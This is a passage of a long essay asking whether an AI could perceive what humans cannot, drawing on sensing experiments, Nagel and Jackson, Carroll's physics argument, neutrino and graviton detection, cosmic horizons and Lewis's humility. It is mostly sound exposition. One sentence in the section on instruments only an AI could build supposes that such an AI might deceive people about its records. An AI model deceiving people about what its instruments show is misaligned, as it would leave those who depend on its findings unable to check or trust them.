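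N2, the premise that AI is not tied to human senses, is therefore true but weaker than it seems, because an AI isn't tied to any other senses either, and today people choose nearly all the ones it gets. In 2018 Mingmin Zhao and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a system that tracks people through walls using weak radio waves, which pass through an interior wall and reflect off human bodies. People can't read the raw reflections well enough to label them for training, so the researchers filmed the same scenes with a camera, used existing software to draw a stick figure over each person, and trained a neural network to produce matching stick figures from the radio signals alone. The network could then track people behind walls, out of the camera's view.

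By the definitions above, that system perceives people whom nobody in the room can see. But engineers picked the radio frequency and built the antennas, the training examples came from ordinary video, and the output is a drawing that anyone can understand.

Sminchisescu applies Uexküll's idea of the Umwelt to machines. A bat, a person, an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot can share a street but perceive different worlds, because their sensors, bodies and abilities differ. He proposes a world model that many machines could share, with sensors specialized to each machine. He also argues that machine perception remains unsolved. A system that correctly labels a door may still be unable to determine whether it swings or slides, or whether something is blocking it. Adding sensors alone doesn't fix this, so a machine that detects far more than a person might still perceive less.

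At least once, a machine has acquired a sense that nobody planned. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex reported an experiment with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a design and keeps those that score best. They used it to wire transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal. Some of the high-scoring circuits were radio receivers instead, which used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

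Bird and Layzell's circuit is a better precedent for the narrow-band argument than anything in the electromagnetic spectrum itself, because it detected something they had not thought to look for. An advanced AI that designed its own sensors might surprise people in the same way much more often. However, Bird and Layzell did work out what their circuit was doing, and it had picked up ordinary radio waves.

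### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

Even if people can detect everything that another perceiver detects, they may not know what its experience is like. Thomas Nagel made this point in 1974 in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* He argued that learning everything about a bat's calls, ears and brain wouldn't tell a zoologist what it is like for the bat to find its way by echoes. That can be understood only from the bat's point of view, while physical descriptions are meant to be understandable from any point of view. His argument was about the bat's experience, not the echoes themselves, which a sonar engineer can measure.

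In *Epiphenomenal qualia*, Jackson (1982) makes a related argument using two imaginary people. Fred can see at least one color that nobody else can. Scientists learn every physical fact about his eyes and brain, including how he responds to wavelengths that other people can't tell apart, but they still don't know what the extra color looks like. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about color vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, Jackson says, she learns something new. He concludes that some information isn't physical, so physicalism, the view that all correct information is physical, is false.

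Many philosophers accept the story but reject the conclusion. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains abilities, such as recognizing and imagining red, but doesn't learn a new fact. Others say she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Jackson himself later gave up the conclusion.

If an AI with an infrared camera did experience infrared, people studying it would be in the same position as Jackson's scientists studying Fred. They could know the wavelength and brightness of everything in front of the camera, and every step by which the AI processed the signal, without knowing what infrared was like for the AI. They would be missing an experience but, according to the replies to Jackson just described, no physical fact.

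On Jackson's original view they would be missing a fact, but that wouldn't support N4 either, because N4 is about physical properties and the missing fact is not physical. Jackson also held that the felt qualities of experience, which philosophers call qualia, have no effects on the physical world. According to C1, an AI registers a phenomenon only if the phenomenon changes its physical state. If Jackson and C1 are both right, no sensor could detect qualia, so an AI couldn't detect what red looks like to Mary, and Mary couldn't detect what infrared looks like to the AI.

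Whether any AI has experiences is an open question, and there is no agreed test. Asking the system doesn't help much, since a model trained on human writing can produce a vivid description of a sunset whether or not it experiences anything. If no AI has experiences, the narrow-band argument gets the comparison backwards in this sense of "perceive", because people would perceive red while an AI would perceive nothing.

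### Experiments on added senses

Researchers have given animals and people new kinds of sensory input, and some of the results show a difference between detecting something new and having a new experience.

Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013) gave rats at Duke University an infrared sense. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Could Enhance Our Senses* describes the procedure. The team first trained six rats to poke their noses into whichever port had a visible light shining above it. They then mounted an infrared detector on each rat's head and wired it to electrodes in the brain's touch area, among neurons that respond to the whiskers. The stimulation grew stronger as a rat approached an infrared source or turned to face it. When the researchers replaced the visible lights with infrared ones, none of the rats used the new signal at first, but after about 26 days of practice all six were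 finding the right port.

The rats perceived infrared in the full sense used here, since they tracked it and acted on it. The neurons also still responded to the whiskers months later, so the new sense hadn't replaced the old one. Six animals is a small group, but all of them learned the task. The experiment can't show whether infrared came to feel like a touch on the whiskers, like a kind of sight, or like neither.

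People can at least describe what such a change is like. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues published a study of sensory substitution, which feeds the information from one sense through another. They fitted the back of a dentist's chair with 400 vibrating points in a 20-by-20 grid and connected it to a television camera, which turned the pattern of light in the picture into a pattern of vibration on the skin. Blind people learned to recognize faces and common objects this way. It mattered that they could aim the camera themselves. With practice doing so, they reported objects as being in front of them rather than as tickling on their backs.

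In 2025, Yuqian Ma and colleagues in China described infrared contact lenses that need no electronics or surgery. Tiny particles in the lenses absorb infrared light at wavelengths between about 800 and 1,600 nanometers and give off visible light. Wearers could read coded flashes from an infrared lamp and tell which direction the light came from. They did this better with their eyes closed, because infrared passes through the eyelids more easily than visible light does. One version turned three infrared wavelengths into red, green and blue, so wearers could tell them apart by color.

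The lenses fall far short of night vision. They respond only to fairly strong infrared sources, and they blur fine detail because the particles scatter light so close to the eye. The wearers saw familiar colors that stood for infrared wavelengths, so the lenses produced no new sensation.

In the same year, James Fong and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington reported an experiment that did the reverse. The eye has three kinds of color receptor, called cones, one of which responds most strongly to medium wavelengths. Ordinary light cannot stimulate these medium cones alone, because every wavelength that affects them also affects at least one other kind. The researchers mapped the individual cones in a small patch of each participant's retina, then tracked the eye's movements and aimed tiny pulses of laser light almost entirely at the medium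 cones.

All five participants saw a blue-green more saturated than any they knew, which the researchers named "olo". To match it to the purest blue-green light available, participants had to dilute olo with white. When the researchers deliberately misaimed the laser so that its pulses landed on all kinds of cone, the effect disappeared. Five people is again a small sample, and some of them were co-authors of the study. The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo is only a more saturated green and not a new color. Either way, an ordinary, visible green laser beam gave the participants a color experience that no natural scene could have given them.

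## The argument from causal connection

The infrared contact lenses and the rats' implants used materials that engineers already knew would respond to infrared. The causal-connection argument is that people could observe anything an AI could register, including phenomena nobody has discovered. Its premises are that an AI registers only what changes its physical state (C1), that what changes one piece of ordinary matter can change another (C2), and that people can amplify such a change until they can observe it (C3).

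### A strong version and a weak one

People who use this argument often move between two versions of it. The strong version is that every phenomenon has some causal link to things people can observe. The weak version is that whatever affects an AI could also affect an instrument that people can read.

The strong version is hard to defend, because a phenomenon with no link to anything people observe would leave no evidence that it existed. Cosmologists also think some galaxies are so far away that their light will never reach Earth. These galaxies don't contradict the weak version, since they can't affect an AI on Earth either.

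The weak version is enough to defeat N4, the premise that what an AI registers would stay inaccessible to humans. N4 requires a property that changes the state of an AI but could never change the state of any instrument people can read. If the weak version is true, no such property exists. People may remain ignorant of a great deal, but an AI would receive no signal that people using the same instruments in the same place didn't.

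The weak version rules out exclusive access only in principle. It doesn't imply that people own the right instrument, can afford one or would understand what it showed.

### C1 and reasoning about unseen things

C1 also applies to discoveries made by reasoning. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on his first night of looking. Le Verrier had never seen Neptune, but its gravity had moved Uranus, and light from Uranus had reached telescopes. An AI that worked out the existence of something hidden would also have to start from data, and people could collect the same data.

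C1 also implies that an AI's processors are poor detectors. A typical memory cell stores a bit as tens of thousands of electrons, and the circuit that reads it registers only whether the charge is above or below a threshold, so a disturbance of a few hundred electrons normally leaves the bit unchanged. But physicists have built camera chips that can count individual electrons. If some faint unknown phenomenon disturbs electrons in silicon, a purpose-built instrument should detect it long before an AI's processor does.

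### C2 and identical particles

C2 is the premise that a defender of N4 has most reason to attack. Its main support is that AI hardware and scientific instruments are made of the same kinds of particle, and that particles of one kind are exactly alike. Chemistry depends on electrons being identical. No two identical electrons in an atom can occupy the same state, so they fill a series of shells, which gives each element its properties. If electrons came in slightly different varieties, this rule wouldn't hold between varieties, and the periodic table would look quite different. A field that pushes on an electron in an AI's processor must therefore push in the same way on an electron in a laboratory.

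The arrangement of a device's particles affects what it can detect. A metal aerial picks up a broadcast that a lump of the same metal would not, so an AI's hardware might respond to something because of its particular layout. But people could copy that layout by building a second processor from the same plans and running the same program on it.

They could also read the first processor's memory, since engineers design computers so that people can copy out the contents. An AI that registered an unknown phenomenon would be an instrument for detecting it, and its memory would contain the signal even if no one could interpret it.

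### Carroll's argument that nothing is missing

A defender of N4 might still suspect that some undiscovered force acts on ordinary matter. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that this is very unlikely. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) claims that physicists already know all the particles and forces that matter in what he calls the everyday-life regime. This regime covers the energies, temperatures and densities that people normally encounter, and he explicitly includes technology.

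He starts from effective field theory. In modern physics, particles are vibrations in fields that fill space. An effective field theory describes these fields only up to a chosen energy, called the cutoff and written Λ. Unknown heavy particles may exist above the cutoff, or space itself may behave differently there. At low energies, any such effects appear only in the values of a few measurable quantities, such as masses, and in small corrections. Donoghue (2019), in *Gravitons and Pions*, points out that physicists can therefore make predictions without knowing what happens at higher energies.

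An effective field theory comes with a statement of where it should work, which is at energies below its cutoff. Carroll contrasts this with Newton's law of gravity, whose equation gave no indication of where it would fail. It might have failed for fast objects, very weak forces or antimatter, and only observation could show where.

The next step is to identify the right theory. What the physicist Frank Wilczek calls the Core Theory combines the Standard Model, which covers all the known particles and every force except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity. Wilczek (2015) writes in *Physics in 100 Years* that physicists have tested its equations far more severely than chemistry, biology or engineering requires. According to Carroll, accelerators have explored collisions between individual particles up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts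 per particle and nuclear reactions in the Sun involve less than 10⁸. He sets the top of the everyday regime at 10⁹, about a hundredth of the energy accelerators have reached.

The known fields might still behave in unexpected ways within that range. For a single field φ, the energy contains a series of terms that includes

c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

The c's are plain numbers that physicists expect to be near 1. Each successive term is divided by one more power of Λ. At an energy E, the φ⁶ term is smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of about (E/Λ)². For a chemical reaction at 10 electronvolts and a cutoff of 10¹¹ electronvolts, that factor is 10⁻²⁰. Carroll admits that the expectation about the c's isn't a theorem, but experiments also limit their values.

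For the remaining case, fields nobody has discovered, he relies on crossing symmetry. Suppose an unknown particle, X, could move the electrons in a computer chip. In quantum field theory, the formula for X bouncing off an electron also describes a process in which an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate to produce an X and an anti-X. Physicists convert one process into the other by rotating its diagram a quarter turn and treating particles that travel backward in time as antiparticles. So if X interacts with ordinary matter, physicists can make it by colliding ordinary matter at high enough energy.

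The Large Electron-Positron Collider, near Geneva, provided a good test by producing millions of Z bosons, short-lived particles that can decay into any sufficiently light particle that interacts with them. An X would escape without leaving a track, but each additional way to decay shortens the Z boson's life and blurs its measured energy by a predictable amount. The blurring corresponded to 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of invisible particle, close to the three known kinds of neutrino. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than half a Z boson interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact far too weakly to affect a computer noticeably.

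Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these would have to be rare, because their total mass can't exceed the mass of dark matter in this part of the galaxy. If each one weighed about 320 times as much as a proton, there could be at most about one per liter of space, compared with more than 10²² molecules in a liter of air.

An unknown force might also be too weak to detect from single particles but add up across many of them, as gravity does. Laboratory measurements show that any new force reaching farther than a tenth of a millimeter must be weaker than gravity, which is negligible between objects the size of a person. At a thousandth of a millimeter, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity and still be only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

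Undiscovered fields must then be too heavy, too weakly coupled or too rare to make a difference in everyday conditions. A data center is an everyday environment in this sense, so if Carroll is right, no unknown phenomenon is changing what an AI's processors do. An AI would need special equipment to look beyond everyday conditions, as physicists do.

### Limits and objections

Carroll doesn't claim to have proved any of this. He excludes dark matter, black holes and the early universe, and he expects physicists to find more particles. He also lists some loopholes. For example, a force might depend on how a whole object is arranged, so that a human brain produces it and a cantaloupe made of the same particles doesn't. The outcomes of quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern, or the world might not be wholly physical. But in *We Know All The Particles And Forces That We’re Made Of*,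 he says that finding that quantum field theory fails in the everyday world would be one of the most surprising discoveries in the history of science.

The loophole about arrangement looks like the most useful one for N4, because an AI's hardware could have an arrangement that nothing else has. But the force would also act on an exact copy of that hardware, which people could use as their instrument.

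In *Perspectives and Questions*, a survey of particle physics, Quigg (2026) lists the range in which local quantum field theory is valid as an open question, and Carroll's argument depends on the answer. Quigg also notes that nobody has confirmed that the Higgs field gives the electron its mass, which determines the size of atoms. In 2010, a reader of *One Last Stab*, a blog post with an early version of Carroll's argument, complained that nobody could claim to know the laws of everyday life without understanding where mass comes from. The complaint has some force against Carroll's wording, but it does little to weaken C2, because the response of a chip or an instrument depends on its electrons' mass, not on where that mass comes from, and physicists have measured the electron's mass very precisely.

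The physicist Don Page raises a more direct objection in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), writing that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. He is right that nobody has checked the particles in a living brain against the equations. Carroll's evidence is indirect, namely that the brain contains the same particles as everything else, at energies that physicists have tested thoroughly.

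Even if Page's suspicion is correct, it may not help N4. An unknown effect that occurs only in conscious beings wouldn't occur in an AI that isn't conscious. If the AI is conscious, the effect should also be able to occur in people, since they are conscious too. A defender of N4 would need physics that affects conscious machines but not conscious people, and Page's objection gives no reason to expect that.

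### Neutrinos and the limits of amplification

One practical difficulty for C3 is that some things hardly interact with matter at all. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a typical neutrino could cross about a thousand light-years of solid matter, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines announced that they had detected neutrinos using tanks of water and detecting liquid beside a nuclear reactor. More than 10 trillion neutrinos crossed each square centimeter there every second, and they recorded about three events an hour.

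Carroll estimates that about one in 10²¹ of the neutrinos that pass through a human body interacts with it. About 65 billion neutrinos from the Sun cross each square centimeter every second, so about 3×10¹⁴ pass through a person each second, and 10²¹ in about six weeks. Carroll's description of this rate as roughly one interaction in a lifetime therefore seems too low, but one every six weeks is still far too little for anybody to feel.

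Physicists compensate by building large detectors. The chlorine detector that Shapere discussed held about 600 tonnes of fluid and caught about one neutrino every two days. IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, uses a cubic kilometer of ice. A neutrino that hits a nucleus in the ice can produce a charged particle, which gives off faint blue light as it travels. According to The Indian Express' *What the 2026 Physics Nobel winner has done* (2026), 5,160 sensors on 86 cables detect this light.

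IceCube also shows why amplification alone isn't enough. More than a hundred million particles from the atmosphere register in it every day, compared with a few hundred neutrinos, most of which also come from the atmosphere. Amplification would make all these signals larger. The researchers instead look for very high energies and for tracks that come up from below, because the Earth stops nearly everything except neutrinos. In 2013 they reported 28 high-energy events from two years of data, about 11 of which they expected to be background. That excess was the first strong evidence of high-energy neutrinos from deep space.

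Repetition also helps. If the background is random, averaging N measurements reduces it by a factor of √N, so a signal a thousand times smaller than the noise needs about a million measurements before the noise falls to its level. A faint event that happens only once and looks like the background could remain undetected. C3 therefore doesn't hold for every event, but an AI reading the same detector would have the same noise in its data.

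### Dark matter

Dark matter, an obvious candidate for something that instruments can't detect, has already affected them by changing the light that telescopes receive from galaxies. Astronomers infer it from its gravity, because galaxies rotate too fast for their visible matter to hold them together. Nobody has yet recorded an individual particle of it.

One popular theory is that dark matter consists of weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs. If each weighed about as much as a hundred protons, tens of thousands would cross every square centimeter each second. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, in a former gold mine in South Dakota, is designed to detect a WIMP striking a nucleus in ten tonnes of liquid xenon. Results published in July 2025, from 280 days of data, showed no sign of WIMPs heavier than about nine protons. In December 2025 the team announced that it had searched 417 days of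 data for lighter ones, down to about the mass of three protons, and found none.

The December analysis did find what appeared to be neutrinos from the Sun colliding with xenon nuclei in the detector. The statistical support was strong, though slightly short of the usual standard for a discovery. These collisions look almost the same as collisions with light WIMPs, so they will make future searches harder.

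Colliders haven't found dark matter either. Quigg recalls that physicists hoped to produce it at the Large Hadron Collider, but as of September 2026 the Higgs boson was the only new elementary particle found there. WIMPs are only one possibility, and dark matter may interact with ordinary matter only through gravity.

If that's the case, people may never detect a single particle of it, which would be a serious problem for the strong version of the causal-connection argument. An AI would be no better off, because its chips would be subject to the same gravity as ten tonnes of xenon and weigh much less.

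### Can anyone detect one graviton?

Gravity may involve an even weaker signal. If gravity follows quantum mechanics, as the other forces do, gravitational waves consist of particles called gravitons, just as light consists of photons. The physicist Freeman Dyson doubted that anyone could ever detect a single graviton.

LIGO, the American observatory that first recorded gravitational waves, measures tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. Quantum effects make the mirrors jitter, though heavier mirrors jitter less. In his 2012 lecture *Is a Graviton Detectable?*, Dyson showed that mirrors steady enough to reveal one graviton would be so heavy that they would collapse into a black hole. He didn't claim to have ruled out every other design, but he calculated that a detector with the mass of the Earth would absorb only about four gravitons from the Sun in five billion years. In the Institute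 for Advanced Study's *How Incompatible Worldviews Can Coexist*, he hypothesized that no conceivable apparatus could observe a single graviton.

Rothman and Boughn had taken up his question earlier, in *Can Gravitons Be Detected?* (2006). They imagined a perfectly efficient detector with the mass of Jupiter, in close orbit around a neutron star, and found that it would detect about one graviton every ten years. Neutrinos would trigger it far more often, and a shield thick enough to stop them would collapse into a black hole.

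Tobar, Manikandan and colleagues (2023) make a more practical proposal in *Detecting single gravitons with quantum sensing*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They suggest cooling a metal bar until its main vibration has the lowest energy that quantum mechanics allows, then monitoring that energy continuously. When a gravitational wave passes, the energy may jump up by exactly one unit. If energy is conserved, the bar has then absorbed one graviton.

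The method works because a wave that LIGO can record contains about 10³⁶ gravitons, and the bar couples to them so weakly that it absorbs very few. The bar's atoms also vibrate together, so the absorption rate grows with its mass. The researchers calculated that an 1,800-kilogram aluminum bar could absorb about one graviton per second from a strong wave at the right frequency.

A bigger bar isn't always better. The chance of finding exactly one unit of energy in the bar is

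P = |β|² e^(−|β|²)

where β measures how strongly the wave has driven it. This peaks at about 37%, when |β| is 1. Beyond that, the bar is more likely to absorb several gravitons at once. For the wave from two neutron stars whose merger LIGO recorded in 2017, Tobar and colleagues calculate an ideal mass of about 15 kilograms of beryllium, cooled to a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero. LIGO would record the same wave, which would help to distinguish a graviton from stray heat.

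By the paper's formula, a plain 15-kilogram beryllium bar with the right frequency would be about 65 meters long and little more than a centimeter thick. The researchers call the requirements challenging, and for some sources unfeasible. According to a report on SoylentNews, a laboratory at Yale controlled single units of vibration in about a nanogram of liquid helium in 2022, and the next prototype will weigh about a gram. Igor Pikovski, who led the proposal, thinks a working detector could be ready in a decade or two. He tells Nautilus, in *We Will Find a Graviton Before We Find Dark Matter* (2026), that he would bet on finding a graviton before dark matter.

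Carney (2024), in *Comments on graviton detection*, accepts that such a detector could click when it absorbs one graviton, but denies that the click would be evidence for gravitons. A continuous wave with no particles in it, acting on a bar that obeys quantum mechanics, would produce clicks at the same average rate. In principle, the variance in the number of clicks could settle the question. With a continuous wave, the variance is never less than the average number of clicks, while some quantum waves would give a smaller variance. However, the difference would be too small to measure, because it shrinks with the square of the detector's efficiency, which Carney puts at about 10⁻³³ for one existing experiment.

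*Demystifying graviton detection* (Pikovski, 2026) concedes that detecting a graviton wouldn't be final proof that gravity is quantum, but argues that explaining the result with a continuous wave requires giving up the conservation of energy. Carney had already answered that the experiment couldn't reveal this violation, because nobody measures the wave's energy after it passes. *When Geometry Radiates Review* (2025) also treats proving that gravity is quantum as much harder than detecting a graviton.

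Carney seems right about what a click would prove, but the disagreement is over how to interpret it. An AI connected to the bar would detect the same clicks as everyone else and have the same two possible explanations for them. If Dyson was right that no conceivable apparatus can detect a graviton, then an AI could not design one that does.

### Instruments only an AI could build

The best objection to the weak version concerns the phrase "in principle". Suppose a future AI put a detector with the mass of Jupiter into orbit around a neutron star and solved the neutrino problem. People might be unable to design, build or pay for such a detector. It would be odd to say that they had access to gravitons in principle because they could have built one if they had been far more capable.

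That is a fair complaint, but the detector's readings would still be physical records. Each click would be stored as a charge in a memory cell or a mark on some other material, and people could copy, plot or print it even if they couldn't build the detector. Most astronomers couldn't build the telescopes they use, and AI programs have already proposed detector designs that physicists hadn't thought of. If the AI shared its records, people would have access to the gravitons in the same way that most scientists have access to neutrinos.

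The difficulty is checking the records. In early 1610 Galileo announced that he had seen four moons around Jupiter, when hardly anyone else had a telescope good enough to look for them. Johannes Kepler at first supported him on trust, then later that year borrowed one of Galileo's telescopes and saw the moons for himself. Suppose only an AI could build the instrument. People could inspect it and test it on signals they already understood, but they couldn't build a second one independently, so an error or a deception might be hard to catch.

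Records also have to survive. At CMS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, which produces far more data than anyone can store. Electronics decide within a few millionths of a second whether to keep each crossing. They keep about 100,000 a second for a closer look and permanently discard the rest. Since 2024, a neural network trained to flag unusual collisions has made some of these choices. The discarded collisions changed the state of a machine, but no one will ever be able to examine them. The engineers could have saved any one of them, as the weak version requires, but they had no practical way to save them all.

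## Things with no usable causal link

According to the strong version of the causal-connection argument, every phenomenon has some causal link to things people can observe. Weakly interacting particles such as neutrinos don't refute this. Harder cases are things whose effects never reach us and things that may have no effects at all. An AI might or might not be better able than a person to learn about them.

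### The cosmic event horizon

Light from a star that explodes a thousand light-years away reaches Earth after a thousand years, but light from an explosion today in a sufficiently distant galaxy will never reach us.

The universe is expanding, and the farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes. In the standard model that Davis (2025) uses for the diagrams in *The Expanding Universe*, galaxies about 14 billion light-years away recede at the speed of light. This doesn't violate relativity, because the space between them and Earth is growing and the galaxies aren't overtaking light as they move through space.

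The expansion is also accelerating, for reasons that physicists don't understand but label "dark energy". The acceleration creates a cosmic event horizon, a distance beyond which light that sets out today will never reach Earth. Its present distance is

d = c ∫ dt / a(t)

where c is the speed of light, a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today, and the sum runs from now into the infinite future. As a grows, each further year of travel adds less to the total. With Davis's figures, the total never exceeds about 16 billion light-years.

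Light that leaves a galaxy today from 20 billion light-years away will never reach Earth. The galaxy is receding at about 1.4 times the speed of light, so the light loses ground at first. On a map that stretches with the universe, so that galaxies keep their places, the light crosses half the distance to Earth in roughly its first 16 billion years. But the map keeps stretching, and even in infinite time the light covers only 16 of the 20 billion light-years, while the actual distance between the light and Earth keeps growing.

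Light from a galaxy 15 billion light-years away also gets farther from us at first, but it eventually reaches us. *Through the Looking Glass* (2010) explains that the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light can increase and overtake light that started beyond it. We can therefore still receive light from some galaxies that are receding faster than light.

People can see many galaxies beyond the event horizon by light that left them billions of years ago. The most distant objects whose light could have reached Earth by now are about 46 billion light-years away, so the event horizon encloses only about 4% of the observable universe by volume. Astronomers can predict roughly how the galaxies beyond the horizon have aged, but they can't learn whether a particular star in one of them exploded today.

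An AI on Earth can't learn this either, and sending a probe wouldn't help. A probe that left now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are up to 16 billion light-years away today. But if the galaxy is now more than about 8 billion light-years away, the probe's report will never reach Earth.

All this assumes that dark energy keeps behaving as it does now. According to *An Introduction into the Theory of Cosmological Structure Formation* (2012), an event horizon of this kind exists only if dark energy's pressure is below minus a third of its energy density. If the pressure rose above that threshold permanently, light from any galaxy would eventually reach us. On present evidence, though, the horizon is a clear counterexample to the strong version.

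### Inside a black hole

*Particle Physics and Inflationary Cosmology*, a book by the physicist Andrei Linde, compares an observer in an exponentially expanding universe to someone surrounded by a black hole. An ordinary black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary that not even light can escape. Unlike the cosmic horizon, it surrounds a small region that a probe could enter.

The black hole at the center of the galaxy M87 has a mass about 6.5 billion times the Sun's. General relativity predicts that a probe crossing its horizon would detect nothing unusual, because gravity there pulls almost equally on the probe's front and back. If the black hole doesn't rotate, a probe that fell from far away would take about twelve hours to get from the horizon to the center. For most of that time, its instruments would work normally and could measure the increasing stretch of gravity and the gas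 falling in alongside. The probe could also receive radio messages from outside, but any reply it sent would travel inward too.

As the probe approached the horizon, people watching from a safe distance would receive its signals further and further apart and at longer and longer wavelengths. They would never receive a signal sent after it crossed.

An AI on board the probe could perceive things that people outside would never learn, as N4 requires. The causal-connection argument fails at C3, the premise that people can amplify a change until they observe it. The probe's circuits can amplify a reading by any amount and show it on a bright screen, but the light from the screen can't get out.

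An AI that falls into a black hole can observe the interior because of its location, not its intelligence or senses. Suppose two identical AIs with identical sensors travel to the black hole in M87, and one stays in orbit while the other falls in. Only the second learns anything about the interior. A human astronaut who fell in with it could read its sensor data, and a person who fell in alone would learn things that no AI outside could ever find out.

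An AI would have a practical advantage over a person in reaching M87, which is about 55 million light-years away, because a machine can be switched off for the journey. But this would not give it any extra way of perceiving what it finds there.

Information that falls into black holes may also eventually get out. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly lose energy as radiation, and many physicists now think this radiation carries away a scrambled record of whatever fell in. M87's black hole would take roughly 10⁹⁷ years to evaporate. Even if the record exists, someone would have to collect an enormous amount of faint radiation and work out how to unscramble it to read it.

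### The cells of one dinosaur

Records also get scrambled on Earth. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives the example of Bob, a dinosaur who lived about 90 million years ago where Wolpert's house now stands. Nobody will ever know how many cells Bob had, but anyone can understand the question. Wolpert mentions Bob as a contrast to his main interest, truths that people can't even conceive of.

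At any given moment, the number of cells in Bob's body had a definite value, give or take some that were in the middle of dividing. The number also had effects, because each cell used oxygen, gave off heat and added to Bob's weight. So if the strong version of the causal-connection argument fails here, it fails because those effects have scattered.

Even when a record is lost, the present probably still depends on it. Leaving aside quantum measurement, which is disputed, the known laws of physics never turn two different pasts into exactly the same present. If Bob had had one more cell, some molecules in today's air, sea and rock would be in slightly different places. The record is lost in the sense that this difference is spread so thinly over so many particles that no one could collect and decode it.

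Some of it has also left the planet, because part of Bob's body heat escaped into space as infrared radiation. That radiation is now about 90 million light-years away and moving at the speed of light, so nothing sent from Earth can catch it. Even a survey of every atom on Earth might therefore not be enough to determine how many cells he had.

An observer 90 million light-years away would be receiving light from Bob's time today. But according to the formula for telescope resolution, the observer would need a mirror about five light-years wide just to make out an animal ten meters long, and Bob's skin would still hide his cells.

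Paleontologists could still estimate the size of Bob's species from fossils, and use that to guess the number of cells to within perhaps a factor of ten. An AI might improve on this estimate by noticing something in the bones that people had missed. But if none of the surviving evidence favors one exact number over the next, greater intelligence won't determine the exact count. The same goes for the particle collisions that the CMS detector discards. An AI or a person could have counted Bob's cells by being there at the time with the right scanner, so the limit again comes from the observer's position, in time as well as space.

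Wolpert puts Bob in the same group as events inside a black hole and events beyond the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light. He writes that all of them are unknown because human engineering isn't good enough. That fairly describes Bob's bones and perhaps his scattered molecules, but it understates the problem with horizons. If relativity is right, no improvement in engineering would bring us a signal from beyond one. *Through the Looking Glass* also shows that the distance he names isn't the true horizon.

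### Lewis and Langton on hidden natures

As with Bob's cells, we don't know exactly where most ants were a million years ago, an example Rae Langton and Robichaud (2011) give in *What Lies Beneath?*. They think this ignorance is trivial and unlikely to worry anyone. They contrast it with ignorance of what things are like in themselves, which troubled Kant.

Physics describes an electron's charge by what it makes the electron do, such as repel other electrons and attract protons. Some philosophers think that the electron must also have an intrinsic nature, meaning what it is like apart from its relations to anything else, and that nobody can find out what this nature is. They call this view humility. If they are right, no observer, at any time or place, could have learned the electron's intrinsic nature by measurement.

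On Langton's reading, which other Kant scholars dispute, Kant reached this conclusion in three steps.

- People know about a thing only if it affects them, directly or through an instrument.
- Things must have intrinsic properties, because a substance that can exist on its own needs some properties that don't depend on anything else.
- Intrinsic properties don't by themselves give a thing any power to affect others. Kant thought God could have created a substance with its intrinsic properties and no powers at all.

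Intrinsic properties exist but never affect anyone, so people remain ignorant of them. Kant had no patience with those who complained about this. He wrote that they wanted to "be acquainted with things without senses".

Kant, as Langton reads him, would reject Malik's suggestion that an AI might see reality more authentically than people do. Things affect an AI with an infrared camera differently than they affect people, but the AI still learns only what they do to its camera.

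The American philosopher David Lewis reached a similar conclusion without claiming that intrinsic properties are inert. He called it Ramseyan humility, after Frank Ramsey, whose method of restating theories he used. Suppose the complete, final theory of physics is just this: "Charged things repel each other, and massive things attract each other." Ramsey's method replaces the names of the properties with placeholders: "There are two properties such that things with the first repel each other and things with the second attract each other." Lewis argued that any observation that supports the original theory supports the restated one equally.

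Suppose the two properties swapped jobs, so that whatever makes electrons repel each other made planets attract each other, and vice versa. The restated theory would still be true and every experiment would turn out the same, so no experiment could show which property does which job. Lewis made the same point by imagining a property replaced by another, such as one that exists but has no job, which he called an idler. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties*, Frank Jackson added that two properties might even take turns in one job without anyone noticing.

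The swap makes sense only if a property could have played a different role. Many philosophers deny this and hold that charge is just whatever behaves as charge does.

Lewis's written argument also has gaps. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, finds every step puzzling. Lewis relies on a proof that the original theory and its restatement have the same strictly logical consequences for observation, but that doesn't show they make the same predictions. For example, "I have a hand" predicts that I have a limb, unlike "I have something", but logic alone won't reveal this difference to someone who lacks the word "hand". Schwarz is more sympathetic to a simpler version of the argument, which says that people know mass only as the thing that plays a certain role, so no experiment could reveal that something else had taken over that role.

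### Schaffer's objection, and what an AI would know

Schaffer (2005), in *Quiddistic Knowledge*, accepts that properties could swap causal roles but denies that this makes people ignorant. He argues that Lewis's reasoning is ordinary skepticism about the external world on a smaller scale. A skeptic says that people can't know they have hands, because everything would seem the same to a brain in a vat fed with false signals. Lewis similarly argues that people can't know which property is charge, because everything would seem the same if it had swapped roles with another. Most philosophers think they have some answer to the skeptic, and Schaffer goes through the main ones to show that each also answers Lewis.

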